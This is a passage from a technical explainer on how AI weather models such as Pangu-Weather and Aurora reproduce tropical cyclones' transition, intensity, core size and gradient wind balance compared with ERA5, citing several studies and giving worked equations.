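The first measures symmetry. Let $Z_{600}$ and $Z_{900}$ be the heights of the two surfaces, so that their difference is the thickness of the layer. Average the thickness over the half of the storm to the right of its direction of travel ($R$), and subtract the average for the left half ($L$):

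$$B = h\left[\overline{(Z_{600}-Z_{900})}_R - \overline{(Z_{600}-Z_{900})}_L\right]$$

Here $h$ is 1 in the Northern Hemisphere and −1 in the Southern. A mature hurricane has warm air all around its centre, so $B$ is close to zero. When cold air reaches one side, the layer there becomes thinner. Transition begins when $B$ exceeds 10 metres. Major hurricanes in Evans and Hart's sample of 61 Atlantic storms rarely crossed that threshold. The layer thickens by about 12 metres for each degree of warming, so 10 metres corresponds to a temperature difference of less than 1°C between the two halves.

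The second measurement shows whether the core is warm or cold. Let $\Delta Z$ be the difference between the highest and lowest points of a pressure surface within the 500 km circle. It indicates how strong the winds are at that level. In a warm-core storm the winds weaken with height, so $\Delta Z$ shrinks, and in a cold-core storm it grows. With only the top and bottom of the layer, the measure is roughly

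$$-V_T^L \approx \frac{\Delta Z_{900}-\Delta Z_{600}}{\ln(900/600)}.$$

If $\Delta Z$ is 150 metres at the lower surface and 110 at the upper one, the result is about +99, which means the storm has a warm core. If the values two days later are 120 and 140, the result is about −49, and the transition is complete.

Weng and Gori found that the AI models reproduced the frequency and timing of extratropical transition reasonably well in two ocean basins where it is common. Bieli, Camargo and colleagues (2019) found in *A global climatology of extratropical transition, Part I* that about half of all tropical cyclones in those basins undergo it. Most become asymmetric before the core turns cold, but in a substantial fraction the core turns cold first, particularly in the North Atlantic.

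The number of transitions counted depends a good deal on the method. Jin and colleagues used the symmetry-and-core method on 984 Southern Hemisphere tracks in ERA5 and counted 600 transitions, or 61 percent. SyCLoPS, the tracker that Han and colleagues used, identifies transitions from humidity and wind shear instead, and gave 506 for the same tracks, or 51 percent. Comparing AI output with ERA5 therefore requires the same transition test as well as the same tracker.

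The time at which a storm completes transition is also uncertain. Evans and Hart compared their completion times with the NHC's for 38 storms. The times agreed within six hours for 20 storms, and the largest gap was three days. If a storm in an AI model completes transition six hours later than in ERA5, that difference is therefore no larger than those often found between this diagnostic and expert judgement.

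The transition result is encouraging, but it depends partly on the good tracks. A storm that reaches the right latitude at the right time meets roughly the right air masses, and those largely determine $B$. Each half of the 500 km circle also contains more than 500 cells of a 0.25° grid, so blurring in the core has little effect on the average. Evans and Hart developed the method on a grid more than four times as coarse. Zhang found similar behaviour in the large-scale flow around Hurricane Larry in 2021, which recurved and strengthened a stationary high-pressure pattern over the Atlantic. NeuralGCM doesn't directly represent the thunderstorms involved, but its errors closely resembled those of ECMWF's model. Jin and colleagues caution that the symmetry-and-core method doesn't resolve a cyclone's inner core, so a simulated storm can go through transition at the right time with its strongest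 winds in the wrong place.

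## Testing how strong the storms get

Pangu-Weather and Aurora differed more clearly in storm strength than in storm paths. Weng and Gori compared the distributions of minimum central pressure and maximum wind in each model with those in ERA5, and Aurora was less biased on both measures. Pangu-Weather's biases were larger for the most intense cyclones, according to Rice University. Because storms in ERA5 are too weak, Aurora's may still be much weaker than real ones.

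Bi and colleagues, who developed Pangu-Weather, tested only the positions of its storms and warned in 2022 that its minimum pressures were often 50 hPa too high. An error of that size makes a very intense typhoon of 920 hPa look like an ordinary one of 970 hPa.

### Comparing two sets of storms

The comparison starts with one number per storm, such as its highest wind over its lifetime. The researcher sorts these numbers from weakest to strongest, separately for the AI model and for ERA5, and compares the two lists rank by rank. If $Q(p)$ is the wind that a share $p$ of the storms stay below, the bias at that point of the distribution is

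$$b(p) = Q_{\text{AI}}(p) - Q_{\text{ERA5}}(p).$$

Suppose the middle storm peaks at 28 metres per second in both lists, but the storm 95 percent of the way up peaks at 45 in ERA5 and 37 in the AI model. Then $b(0.5)$ is 0 and $b(0.95)$ is −8, so the model gets ordinary storms right and makes strong ones too weak. Pressure works the same way, but the signs are reversed because the strongest storms have the lowest pressures.

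Chalumeau and colleagues measured each storm's peak as the strongest wind and the lowest pressure anywhere in a box around its observed track, whether or not a tracker could find a cyclone there. This method includes storms that a model has weakened so much that a tracker would drop them, but the strongest wind in the box may belong to another weather system.

### Why the extreme end needs its own check

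A test of the whole distribution can miss a large error in the strongest storms. Suppose an AI model gets 190 of 200 storms exactly right but makes the ten strongest 15 metres per second too weak. Its average would be only 0.75 metres per second too low. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard check of whether two samples come from the same distribution, measures the largest gap between their cumulative curves. Here the gap can't exceed 10/200, or 0.05. Two samples of 200 need a gap of about 0.14 to count as different at the usual 5 percent level, so the model would pass.

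One remedy is to fix a high threshold in advance and count the storms above it. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) did this for extreme heat and divided the number of observed extremes by the number forecast, so a ratio of 1 is ideal. If ERA5 had ten storms above a threshold and the AI model had four, the ratio would be 2.5. With so few storms the ratio is unstable, because one more or one fewer in the AI model would change it to 2 or 3.3.

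Another approach keeps only the lowest pressure in each ocean basin each year. *The ARP-GEM1 Global Atmosphere Model. Part II* (2024) uses it to compare a physics-based climate model with best tracks. On grids of 55 and 25 km, the model's yearly minima were clearly too high, so AI models are not the only ones that produce weak storms on coarse grids. Some minima also lay outside the regions where cyclones occur, which suggests they came from other kinds of storm. For the Rice study, this method would leave only twelve values per model (six seasons in two basins).

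Scoring the models only on the storms that turned out to be extreme distorts the result. Suppose that the most anyone can know five days ahead is that a storm has a 70 percent chance of peaking at 40 metres per second and a 30 percent chance of peaking at 60. A network that minimizes squared error should forecast the mean, 46. One that minimizes absolute error, as Pangu-Weather and Aurora do, should forecast the median, 40. On the storms that reached 60, the forecast of 40 is always 20 too low, while a model that always predicted 60 would get a perfect score.

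Wessel and colleagues argue that many reports of AI models failing on extremes come from comparisons of this kind. When they looked only at record heat, ECMWF's single high-resolution run predicted higher temperatures than the average of its ensemble (a set of forecasts from slightly different starting points) in more than 80 percent of cases. Its errors on the records were therefore smaller, but that didn't make it a better forecast overall.

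Weng and Gori avoided this selection by including all the storms in their two basins. But muted forecasts still distort the distribution. In the example, three storms in ten reach 60, while none of the median forecasts do.

### The 2023 season

DeMaria and colleagues found that the AI models forecast storm tracks better than the physics-based model but intensity worse. Their four AI models started from the same analysis as the American physics-based model, so their storms were equally strong at first. The physics-based model's intensity errors then grew slowly, while the AI models' errors rose quickly and levelled off at about 40 knots (21 metres per second) after three days. With an underestimate of that size, a 100-knot major hurricane would be forecast as a storm below hurricane strength.

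The average bias was almost as large as the average error, so nearly every forecast was too low. Hurricane Dora, for example, held steady at 115 knots for a day as it passed south of Hawaii in August 2023, but Pangu-Weather forecast a rapid drop in the winds around its core. The exceptions were three forecasts from the older FourCastNet with winds above 500 knots, which the researchers removed from the sample.

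Shifting each forecast to match the storm's current wind, as DeMaria and colleagues had done with its position, reduced the errors considerably. The errors were still larger than those of a simple statistical baseline, which uses only the storm's current state and how past storms typically changed, so by the usual standard the AI models had no skill at forecasting intensity. Pangu-Weather was the best of the four.

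Adding all four AI models to a consensus of conventional intensity forecasts made the consensus less accurate at every forecast time, while adding them one at a time had little effect. The AI models' forecasts were also too similar, with less than half the spread of those from a comparable set of conventional models, so a forecaster who took that similarity as a reason for confidence would have been misled.

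These results are now dated, and the AI models did better in the TCBench comparison of the same season, partly because it used an easier baseline. Gomez and colleagues also divided the AI models' winds by 0.88 to adjust for a bias, which raises them by about 14 percent. That alone would reduce the error of a model whose winds are nearly always too weak.

### Weak storms in the training data

An AI model trained on data that understates the strength of storms will tend to forecast storms that are too weak. If ERA5 gives a typhoon a peak wind of 40 metres per second when the real peak was 70, training treats a forecast of 70 as an error of 30 and adjusts the network towards 40. More training on the same data can't fully correct this, because a network that learned ERA5 perfectly would still produce storms as weak as ERA5's. Bi and colleagues thought that better cyclone data would very probably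 make Pangu-Weather's intensity forecasts more accurate.

The ceiling doesn't account for all of the error in 2023. DeMaria and colleagues point out that ECMWF's physics-based forecasts began about 20 knots too weak, roughly the bias one would expect in ERA5, which also comes from an ECMWF model. The AI models' bias passed that level within 12 hours and kept growing until about the third day, so their storms had apparently become weaker than those in their training data. DeMaria and colleagues attribute part of the extra weakening to the double penalty.

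Training on data with stronger storms should let AI models forecast stronger storms, and some newer models offer a partial test. Google DeepMind trained FGN and the operational version of GenCast on ERA5, then fine-tuned both on ECMWF's operational analyses, where the storms are stronger. Chalumeau and colleagues examined forecasts of 53 storms from 2025 and found that both models still produced weaker winds and higher central pressures than the operational analyses, with distributions closer to ERA5's. ECMWF's physics-based ensemble had an average wind bias of less than 10 percent in either direction.

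That looks like a lasting effect of the first round of training, but the comparison can't establish the cause. Blurring could also have weakened the storms from the strength in the operational analyses to something near ERA5's, and Chalumeau and colleagues caution against inferring causation from the resemblance. A cleaner test would be to train two copies of a model, one on each dataset, and run both on the same storms.

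Microsoft fine-tuned Aurora on similar analyses, but the results for FGN and GenCast suggest that fine-tuning alone may not explain its more realistic storms.

 

The variety of its pretraining data is another possible explanation. Two of the ten pretraining datasets are climate simulations covering 1950 to 2014, and Bodnar and colleagues found that adding them cut errors for extreme values by up to 35 percent. That figure is for weather in general, so the gain for cyclones could be larger or smaller.

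A lack of ocean data may also limit both models. Cyclones draw their energy from warm water, but Gomez and colleagues note that most AI weather models predict only the atmosphere. Neither Pangu-Weather's maps nor Aurora's basic set of weather variables includes sea temperature. The models have to infer it from conditions in the air above, which provide little information about the cold water that a storm can churn up from below.

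### Training a model without strong storms

Very strong storms are also rare, so a network has few examples to learn from. Sun et al. tested a network with no such examples. They removed the strong cyclones from ERA5 data for 1979 to 2015, retrained FourCastNet on the rest, and ran it on some of the strongest storms of 2018 to 2023.

The researchers defined a storm's strength by its central pressure in ERA5. A pressure below 988 hPa corresponds roughly to Category 3 or above on the American scale of hurricane winds, which runs from 1 to 5. For Category 5, they required a pressure below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours. Only 20 storms in the test period met that condition, although the world averages five to seven real Category 5 storms a year.

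The experiment used five training sets:

| Training set | What Sun et al. removed | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Nothing | Fairly good, but somewhat too weak |
| Random | A random 25% of samples, none with a Category 3–5 storm | About as good as Full |
| No strong storms | All samples with a Category 3–5 storm, also about 25% | Pressure barely fell below 980 hPa |
| None in western Pacific | Samples with a Category 3–5 storm there | Much better than with no strong storms |
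| None in North Atlantic | Samples with a Category 3–5 storm there | Much better than with no strong storms |

The random set is a control, the same size as the set without strong storms. If only the networks trained without strong storms forecast badly, a shortage of data can't be the reason. A single training run can turn out unusually well or badly by chance, so Sun et al. trained five networks on each set, starting from different random parameters, for a total of 25.

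The researchers ran every network from 51 slightly different initial states per storm. With 20 storms and five networks, that gives 5,100 forecasts for each training set. They did this twice, first starting a day before each storm's pressure fell to 988 hPa and then starting a day after.

In 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds increased by 140 km per hour in 24 hours. The networks trained on the full and random sets predicted this rapid strengthening about a day late, but almost all their forecasts eventually showed the storm's pressure falling below 970 hPa. The networks trained without strong storms predicted that Lee would weaken at first and then strengthen slowly, and none of their forecasts showed its pressure falling below 980 hPa within five days.

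The same thing happened across the 20 storms. When forecasts began before a storm reached the threshold, the networks trained without strong storms had some skill on the first day, but the predicted strengthening slowed sharply near 988 hPa. When forecasts began after it, the storm was already stronger than any tropical storm in the training data, and the networks weakened it towards the range in that data. A few forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the simulation had become unstable and was about to break down.

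A forecaster could not have detected this failure from the usual scores. The networks trained without strong storms did about as well as the others on global weather, on Category 1 and 2 cyclones, and even on the tracks of the Category 5 storms. Their winds and pressures were also at least as consistent with each other as those of the full version, so a loss of physical balance doesn't explain the failure.

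The networks had trained on many pressures below 988 hPa, because Sun et al. removed only tropical examples and mid-latitude storms often get that deep. Those examples didn't help, apparently because the networks couldn't learn from them how a hurricane reaches such low pressure. Mid-latitude storms work differently, and their winds are less closely tied to their central pressure.

Training on strong cyclones in another ocean did help. Networks trained on no strong western Pacific storms still predicted that all the test storms there would intensify, and many of the predicted storms reached pressures well below 970 hPa. For three of the 13 storms, these networks did about as well as the full version. The North Atlantic result was similar. Sun et al. found this surprising because the maps implicitly contain location information, so a network could have learned that violent storms happen only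 in certain places. They suggest that the remaining gap may simply reflect the smaller number of strong storms in the training data.

### What this implies for Pangu-Weather and Aurora

Pangu-Weather trained on 39 years of ERA5 with the strong storms left in, so it is comparable to the full version of FourCastNet, which forecast unseen Category 5 storms fairly well. The experiment therefore doesn't show that Pangu-Weather's storms are too weak because it can't extrapolate. For most of them, likelier causes are the scarcity of strong storms in the training data, ERA5's underestimates of their strength, and blurring. The result is more relevant to a storm stronger than any in those 39 years, for which Pangu-Weather might well forecast something close to the strongest storm in its training data.

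Aurora's limit may be higher because its training data include climate simulations and millions of time steps from ensemble forecasts. These contain storms that never happened, some of which may be stronger than any in ERA5. But simulated storms can also be too weak, as the ARP-GEM1 results on a 25 km grid show, so a large archive doesn't necessarily contain many useful extremes.

Sun et al. expect their finding to apply to other AI weather models because these learn in much the same way, but they tested only FourCastNet and call the wider implications speculative. FourCastNet is older than Pangu-Weather and needs less computing power. Sun et al. added random noise to its inputs during training to keep the forecasts stable. All five versions had the same noise, so it can't explain the differences between them, though it might affect how well the method works on other models.

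These findings may be consistent with AI models' success at predicting record heat. Wessel and colleagues found that GenCast and FGN predicted record-breaking heat in 2022 better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble did. FGN's score for forecasting the probability of a record three days ahead was 24 percent better. These were local records, higher than any temperature in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017 for the same place, month and hour. A temperature unprecedented in London may be ordinary in Seville, so the models could have learned from similar heat elsewhere. Predicting such a record is more like the partial transfer between ocean basins than like predicting a storm with no precedent anywhere.

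Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, come closer to a counterexample. They used a differentiable weather model, which lets an algorithm calculate how small changes in the initial state alter the forecast. They adjusted the initial state for Hurricane Fiona (2022) so that the forecast storm turned west towards the US coast, as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012, with a central pressure more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's. They found similar solutions for four other Atlantic hurricanes. But the altered Fiona was an extratropical cyclone with a warm core, so it doesn't show that a network can extrapolate from weak hurricanes to strong, purely tropical ones.

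Repeating the storm-removal experiment with Aurora would be more conclusive, but it would take about 20 times as much computing. Each FourCastNet network took about seven days to train on four processors, so all 25 needed roughly 700 processor-days. Pretraining Aurora once took about two and a half weeks on 32 processors of the same type, or about 560 processor-days, so 25 runs would need about 14,000.

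## Testing the size of the storms

Weng and Gori found that both AI models reproduced the range of outer storm sizes in ERA5 well but made the cores too wide, especially in extreme storms. Rice University points out that this matters for estimates of damage, rain and storm surge, which depend on the storm's wind structure as well as its path.

### Measuring a storm on a grid

A surface wind map gives two numbers for each cell, the eastward and the northward wind. To get a storm's size from it, a researcher first turns the map into a profile, the average wind at each distance from the centre. Schenkel, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluating Outer Tropical Cyclone Size in Reanalysis Datasets Using QuikSCAT Data*, did this for four reanalyses older than ERA5, in the same two ocean basins as the Rice study. In outline, they:

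1. redrew the map around the storm's centre, so that every wind had a distance and a direction from it;
2. dropped all winds over land;
3. subtracted the background wind, which they estimated as 0.55 times the storm's own motion, turned 20° anticlockwise;
4. kept only the part of the wind that circles the centre, and averaged it around each ring;
5. discarded rings where the data lay mostly on one side of the storm;
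6. read off the distance at which the average wind falls to a chosen speed.

The inner size is the distance from the centre to the peak of the same profile. Measuring the distance to the windiest cell is quicker, but in a lopsided storm that cell can jump from one side to the other between maps. Some newer AI models, such as the one in *WeatherNext 3* (2026), forecast a storm's extent directly.

Schenkel and colleagues tried six wind speeds for defining a storm's outer size, from 2 to 12 metres per second. At 2, they had trouble separating the storm from the background noise. At 10 and 12, many reanalysis storms had no outer size because their average wind never got that high. Speeds of 6 to 8 worked best in the North Atlantic, and 6 to 10 in the western North Pacific.

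They checked the results against QuikSCAT, a satellite that measured winds over the ocean. The median difference in outer size was between 6 and 18 percent, depending on the basin, the reanalysis and the wind speed used to define the size. For Hurricane Isabel in 2003, all four reanalyses put the 8-metre-per-second radius within 34 km of the satellite's figure, even though their winds near the centre were too weak. The comparison somewhat favours the reanalyses, since they used QuikSCAT data as input.

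ERA5 wasn't one of the four, but its predecessor was, and ERA5 has a finer grid, so the good match in outer size that Weng and Gori found is fairly reassuring.

Schenkel and colleagues also found that in three of the four reanalyses, North Atlantic winds were statistically indistinguishable from the satellite winds beyond about 290 to 430 km from the storm's centre, or five to seven times the grid spacing. If the same multiple holds for ERA5, its winds become reliable somewhere between 140 and 200 km from the centre, well outside a radius of maximum wind of 20 to 60 km.

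### What a 28 km grid can hold

If a typhoon near the equator is centred exactly on a grid point and its strongest winds are 20 km out, the nearest grid points to the centre are 28 km away. No grid point lies on the eyewall, so the smallest radius of maximum wind the map can show is 28 km, which is 40 percent too large. For a storm with a radius of 60 km, the error is much smaller because several grid points lie near the eyewall, at 56 and 63 km from the centre.

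Weak storms tend to have wider cores, and a coarse grid is often good enough for them. *Global kilometre-scale tropical cyclone inner-core vector winds from sparse scalar CYGNSS observations* (2026) compares ERA5 with best tracks and finds that ERA5's quarter-degree grid describes the cores of weak cyclones reasonably well. For Category 4 and 5 storms, however, the typical error in ERA5's maximum wind is 40 metres per second.

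According to *Resolving Tropical Cyclone Intensity in Models* (2018), a quarter-degree model shouldn't produce a realistic number of Category 4 and 5 storms unless the spatial structure of its winds is wrong. One such error would be a storm core that is too wide, because the grid can represent a wide ring of violent wind but not a narrow one. If an AI model on this grid matched the real number of extreme storms, it would be sensible to check the width of their cores before trusting the result.

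Physics-based models improve as their grids get finer. Baker's *On the Realism of Tropical Cyclone Intensification* (2024) compared global models with grid spacings from 28 km to 2.8 km and found that the storms' wind structure was more realistic at about 5 km than on the coarser grids. The high-resolution simulations also reproduced an observed link between rapid strengthening and small cores.

Even specialized models forecast inner size poorly, though. *Are Forecasts of the Tropical Cyclone Radius of Maximum Wind Skillful?* (Trabing, Penny and colleagues, 2024) tested HAFS, a family of American physics-based hurricane models, on North Atlantic storms. On average, its forecasts of the radius were worse than those of a simple statistical baseline. HAFS could still produce about the right mix of sizes, since the study tested individual forecasts, but the result suggests that inner size is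 hard to predict by any method.

Weng and Gori found that the AI models produced wider storm cores than ERA5. The grid can't fully explain the difference, because ERA5's grid is equally coarse. If an eyewall is too narrow for a 28 km cell to capture, both datasets should overstate its radius by a similar amount, so the AI models must be adding some of the extra width.

### How the double penalty widens a core

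The likeliest source of the extra width is the double penalty, the scoring effect that rewards blurred forecasts. A simplified storm called a Rankine vortex shows how it works. At distance $r$ from the centre, its wind is

$$v(r) = \begin{cases} V\,\dfrac{r}{R} & r \le R \\[2ex] V\left(\dfrac{R}{r}\right)^{x} & r > R \end{cases}$$

Here $V$ is the peak wind, $R$ is the radius of maximum wind, and $x$ sets how quickly the wind weakens beyond that radius. Take $V$ = 50 metres per second, $R$ = 30 km and $x$ = 0.5. Suppose a network can predict the storm's strength and shape perfectly, but the centre is equally likely to be at either of two points 30 km apart.

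Under squared error, the best forecast is the average of the two possible wind fields.

Consider a point on the line through the two centres, 45 km from their midpoint. It is 30 km from the nearer centre, where the wind would be 50, and 60 km from the other, where it would be about 35. The average is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(50 + 50\sqrt{\frac{30}{60}}\right) \approx 43 \text{ metres per second},$$

and this is the highest value anywhere along the line. At the midpoint, the two possible winds are equal and opposite, so they cancel. The forecast therefore still has a calm centre and strong winds on both sides of it, but the peak is 43 instead of 50 and lies 45 km out instead of 30.

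Across the line, the average wind peaks only about 26 km from the midpoint, so this forecast storm is an oval. Real position errors can go in any direction. If the true centre is 15 km from the predicted one and equally likely to lie in any direction, the average is a round storm with a peak wind of about 40 metres per second about 42 km from the predicted centre.

This would explain why the error is largest in extreme storms. With $R$ doubled to 60 km, the peak in the two-centre example moves from 60 to 75 km, a 25 percent increase, compared with 50 percent for the smaller core. Strong storms tend to have small cores, so the same uncertainty about position causes a larger relative error in their size.

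Averaging would also explain why the models reproduce outer size well. In the original storm, the wind falls to 12 metres per second about 520 km from the centre. Averaging the two positions changes that distance by less than 1 km.

The same effect applies to weather patterns of any kind. Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, consider a quantity that varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1. If the forecast has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and a correlation of $\rho$ with the truth, the expected squared error is

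$$\sigma^2 + 1 - 2\sigma\rho,$$

which is smallest when $\sigma = \rho$. With a correlation of 0.6, a forecast that varies as much as the real weather has an error of 0.8, while one that varies only 60 percent as much has an error of 0.64. A network trained on this score will learn to mute whatever it can't predict. Large patterns such as a subtropical ridge are highly predictable for days and keep nearly their full strength. Small ones such as an eyewall lose much of theirs.

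One complication for the Rice study is that Pangu-Weather and Aurora minimize absolute error, which favours the median wind over the mean, and the median doesn't widen a core as reliably. If the centre is equally likely to be anywhere along the 30 km line between the two points, the mean wind peaks at 43 metres per second, about 38 km from the midpoint. The median also reaches about 43, but it stays there from 26 to 41 km. The median therefore weakens and flattens the peak without clearly moving it outwards. Since the double penalty is a more secure explanation for weak winds in these two models than for wide cores, it helps to look at their actual forecasts.

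### Cores that widen during a forecast

DeMaria and colleagues used a Rankine vortex to estimate how much blurring could build up over a whole forecast. They gave it a radius of 40 km, $x$ = 0.5 and a peak wind of 53 knots (27 metres per second), the average starting strength of the AI models' storms. Because the AI models' position errors grew by about 15 km every six hours, the researchers moved the vortex by 15 km and found the peak wind and radius that minimised the squared difference from the unmoved vortex within 200 km of the original centre. They then moved the resulting vortex another 15 km and repeated the procedure, for a total of 28 six-hour steps.

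After 120 hours, the best-scoring radius had roughly doubled, to about 80 km, and the winds had weakened. At first the vortex weakened more slowly than the AI models' storms, but it ended up with a similar peak wind.

The calculation treats all 15 km of each step's error as unpredictable, which probably overstates the unpredictable part, since a better network might predict some of it. It also lets only the peak wind and the radius change, so the vortex can't become lopsided or flat-topped, and it uses squared error.

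Pangu-Weather's forecasts show the same behaviour in real storms. In its forecast for Hurricane Dora, the radius of maximum wind, measured at a height of roughly 1.5 km, grew as the core weakened. DeMaria and colleagues found the same in its forecast for Hurricane Lee, over 24 hours when the real storm's strength stayed nearly constant. These are only two storms, but they are direct evidence that a model trained on absolute error can widen a core within a day.

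### Pangu-Weather against ERA5 on the same grid

Shi, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of AI and NWP Models in Operational Severe Weather Forecasting*, examined the inner structure of Pangu-Weather's storms in more detail. The model has run at the Guangdong Meteorological Observatory in southern China since May 2023. They evaluated its forecasts of 13 western Pacific storms from that year, starting it from three sets of initial data: ECMWF's analysis, the American analysis and ERA5.

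For storms with observed winds above 51 metres per second, winds reached at most about 35 metres per second in ERA5, the training data, and about 30 in Pangu-Weather. Most of the shortfall was therefore already in the training data, and the model added about 5 metres per second to it.

In Typhoon Mawar, which reached 68 metres per second, Pangu-Weather's winds were too strong in the eye and too weak in the surrounding vortex compared with ERA5. Blurring has this effect because averaging a calm eye with a violent eyewall raises the wind speed in the eye and lowers it in the eyewall. The model's maximum winds were lower than ERA5's at every height, by about 10 metres per second at the 925 hPa level, which is less than 1 km above the sea. The storm's core was also not warm enough in the middle and upper atmosphere, although the model brought about as much water vapour into the storm as the physics-based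 models did.

Pangu-Weather matched ERA5 on broader features. In both, the strongest winds in Mawar and Typhoon Doksuri were in the north-east quadrant and the weakest in the south-west. A quadrant 250 km across contains dozens of grid cells, so blurring over a few tens of kilometres wouldn't change that pattern much.

Shi and colleagues offer two explanations for the weak structure. The first is that the initial data lose detail when the user reduces them to the model's 0.25° grid. This loss can't account for the gap between Pangu-Weather and ERA5, because the gap was also there when the forecasts started from ERA5 itself. The choice of initial data made almost no difference to the storms' structure, and the errors in storm strength were similar too. The second explanation is that a network trained to minimize average error drifts towards average values, which is a more general statement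 of the double penalty.

The Rice team, unlike DeMaria and colleagues, also used Pangu-Weather's 24-hour network. Both groups found that winds in the storms' cores were too weak, so that network can't be the only cause.

There is less evidence on Aurora's cores. *Evaluating Global Machine Learning Models for Tropical Cyclone Dynamics and Thermodynamics* (Sahu, Sandeep and Kodamana, 2025) compared Aurora with Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and FourCastNet on 50 storms from 2022, ten in each of five ocean basins. All four models reproduced the warm core and the inflow of air near the surface, but made both too weak. Aurora did best overall. Sahu and colleagues attribute the weak winds to both the training data and the double penalty. Aurora may blur its storms less than Pangu-Weather, which would fit the more realistic strength of its storms in the Rice study. But Weng and Gori still found its cores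 too wide.

### Changing the training objective

Comparing finished models with ERA5 can't prove that the double penalty is responsible, because the models differ from ERA5 in many ways at once. A better test changes the training objective and keeps nearly everything else the same. Subich and colleagues did this with GraphCast, whose original training minimized squared error.

The researchers first measured how much detail the original model lost. It smoothed small features noticeably even in a single six-hour step, and the smoothing increased as the forecast went on. By the fifth day, it had lost a quarter of the energy in patterns with a wavelength of about 1,250 km, which is far larger than a hurricane's core, and more in smaller patterns.

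The researchers then continued the training with a score that penalizes muted patterns separately from misplaced ones, so weakening a pattern whose position is uncertain no longer improves the score. They kept the same grid and network design, and used training data that the original model had already used. The smallest wavelength that the model represented realistically fell from about 1,250 km to 160 km.

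Retraining also made the model's cyclones stronger. For Hurricane Ian in 2022, both versions predicted the position five days ahead to within about 125 km, but only the retrained one gave the storm a realistic strength. Over three months of storms that year, the original model's storms were too weak, and increasingly so at longer forecast times. The retrained version's storms stayed about as strong as those in ECMWF's analyses, which are somewhat weaker than the best tracks. The two versions had equivalent position errors.

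This is strong evidence that the training objective causes much of the weakening in GraphCast. The evidence that it also causes the wide cores in the Rice study is less direct, because Subich and colleagues scored their storms on wind, pressure and position rather than core size, and neither Pangu-Weather nor Aurora uses squared error. The double penalty probably explains those cores, but this has not yet been established. Subich and colleagues have released their retrained model, so measuring the radius of maximum wind in both versions of GraphCast would be an easy next step.

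## Testing whether wind and pressure agree

In a real cyclone the pressure field largely determines the wind, so a modelled storm could pass every test of path, strength and size and still be physically impossible. Weng and Gori therefore tested the storms for gradient wind balance, the near-equality of the forces on air circling the centre. Storms from Pangu-Weather and Aurora satisfied this balance less often than storms in ERA5, and Rice University reports notable departures near the storms' centres. Gori warned that a wind field can look realistic and still violate the physics, so a forecaster might not notice the problem on a map.

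### The forces on circling air

Pressure is low at the centre of a cyclone, so the surface on which the pressure equals, say, 500 hPa dips there like the inside of a bowl. Let $Z$ be the height of that surface, $r$ the distance from the storm's centre, $V$ the speed of the air around the centre, and $U$ its speed outwards. The air's outward acceleration is then

$$\frac{dU}{dt} = \frac{V^2}{r} + fV - g\,\frac{dZ}{dr} + F.$$

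All the terms are forces per kilogram of air:

- $V^2/r$ is the centrifugal force, which pushes circling air outwards.
- $fV$ is the Coriolis force, an effect of the Earth's rotation that also points outwards in a cyclone. The factor $f$ is $2\Omega\sin\phi$, where $\Omega$ is the Earth's rotation rate and $\phi$ is the latitude.
- $g\,dZ/dr$ is the inward force from the pressure field, where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. The steeper the bowl, the stronger the force.
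- $F$ is friction.

In a mature and steady storm, the air above the surface layer circles at a nearly constant distance from the centre with little friction. Setting $dU/dt$ and $F$ to zero gives gradient wind balance:

$$g\,\frac{dZ}{dr} = \frac{V^2}{r} + fV.$$

At 20° latitude, $f$ is about 0.00005 per second. For a wind of 50 metres per second 50 km from the centre, the slope has to be

$$\frac{dZ}{dr} = \frac{1}{9.81}\left(\frac{50^2}{50{,}000} + 0.00005 \times 50\right) \approx 0.0054,$$

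or 5.4 metres of height per kilometre. To test a forecast, a researcher runs the calculation the other way. Solving for $V$ gives the gradient wind, the wind that a given slope can support:

$$V = -\frac{fr}{2} + \sqrt{\frac{f^2r^2}{4} + g\,r\,\frac{dZ}{dr}}.$$

If the model's height field rises by only 4 metres per kilometre at that distance, the gradient wind is about 43 metres per second. A forecast wind of 50 metres per second is then about 7 metres per second too strong for the model's pressure field.

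In the real atmosphere, the wind and pressure would quickly adjust to remove such a mismatch. The outward forces would exceed the inward one by about 0.013 metres per second squared, enough to accelerate the air outward to 8 metres per second within ten minutes. A physics-based model calculates this net force at its next time step, but an AI model calculates no forces, so the mismatch can persist in its forecast.

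Many studies of AI models test a simpler relation called geostrophic balance, which leaves out the centrifugal force. It works well for large, gently curving flows outside the tropics, but not in the core of a hurricane. In the example above, the centrifugal force is 20 times the Coriolis force, and geostrophic balance would require a wind of more than 1,000 metres per second. The Coriolis force matters more far from the centre, and at 500 km, with a wind of 12 metres per second, it is about twice the centrifugal force. A model can therefore pass a geostrophic test over the whole globe without having balanced hurricanes.

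### Where the balance holds in real storms

Willoughby (1990), in *Gradient balance in tropical cyclones*, used a large set of research flights through Atlantic hurricanes and tropical storms to measure how closely real storms follow the equation. Within 150 km of the centre, in the lower and middle atmosphere, the typical difference between the wind and the gradient wind was less than 1.5 metres per second, with no bias. By that standard, the 7 metres per second in the example is a large error.

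Willoughby's result applies only to the average around the storm. At a single point the two winds can differ by much more, partly because the storm is moving. If a hurricane heads west at 5 metres per second, its motion adds to the wind on the northern side and subtracts from it on the southern side. Averaging around a ring removes most of this effect.

How closely the wind matches gradient wind balance also depends on height. In *Revisiting gradient wind balance in tropical cyclones using dropsonde observations*, Garcia-Franco and Schwendike (2021) used measurements from instruments that aircraft had dropped into 30 cyclones. On average, the flow was close to balance above the boundary layer, the lowest part of the atmosphere, where surface friction slows the wind. Winds stronger than the gradient wind were more common in the upper part of the boundary layer, near the radius of maximum wind.

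At the top of a storm, the equation may have no solution. The warm core makes the pressure surfaces bulge upwards there, so their height falls with distance from the centre. If it falls too steeply, the number under the square root becomes negative. At 20° latitude and 100 km from the centre, a fall of 7 millimetres per kilometre is steep enough to do this. *On the violation of gradient wind balance* reports violations at the top of 12 simulated cyclones, and shows that slight changes in the position and width of the warm core can cause them. A researcher who ran the test too high up would therefore find failures even in a good physics-based simulation.

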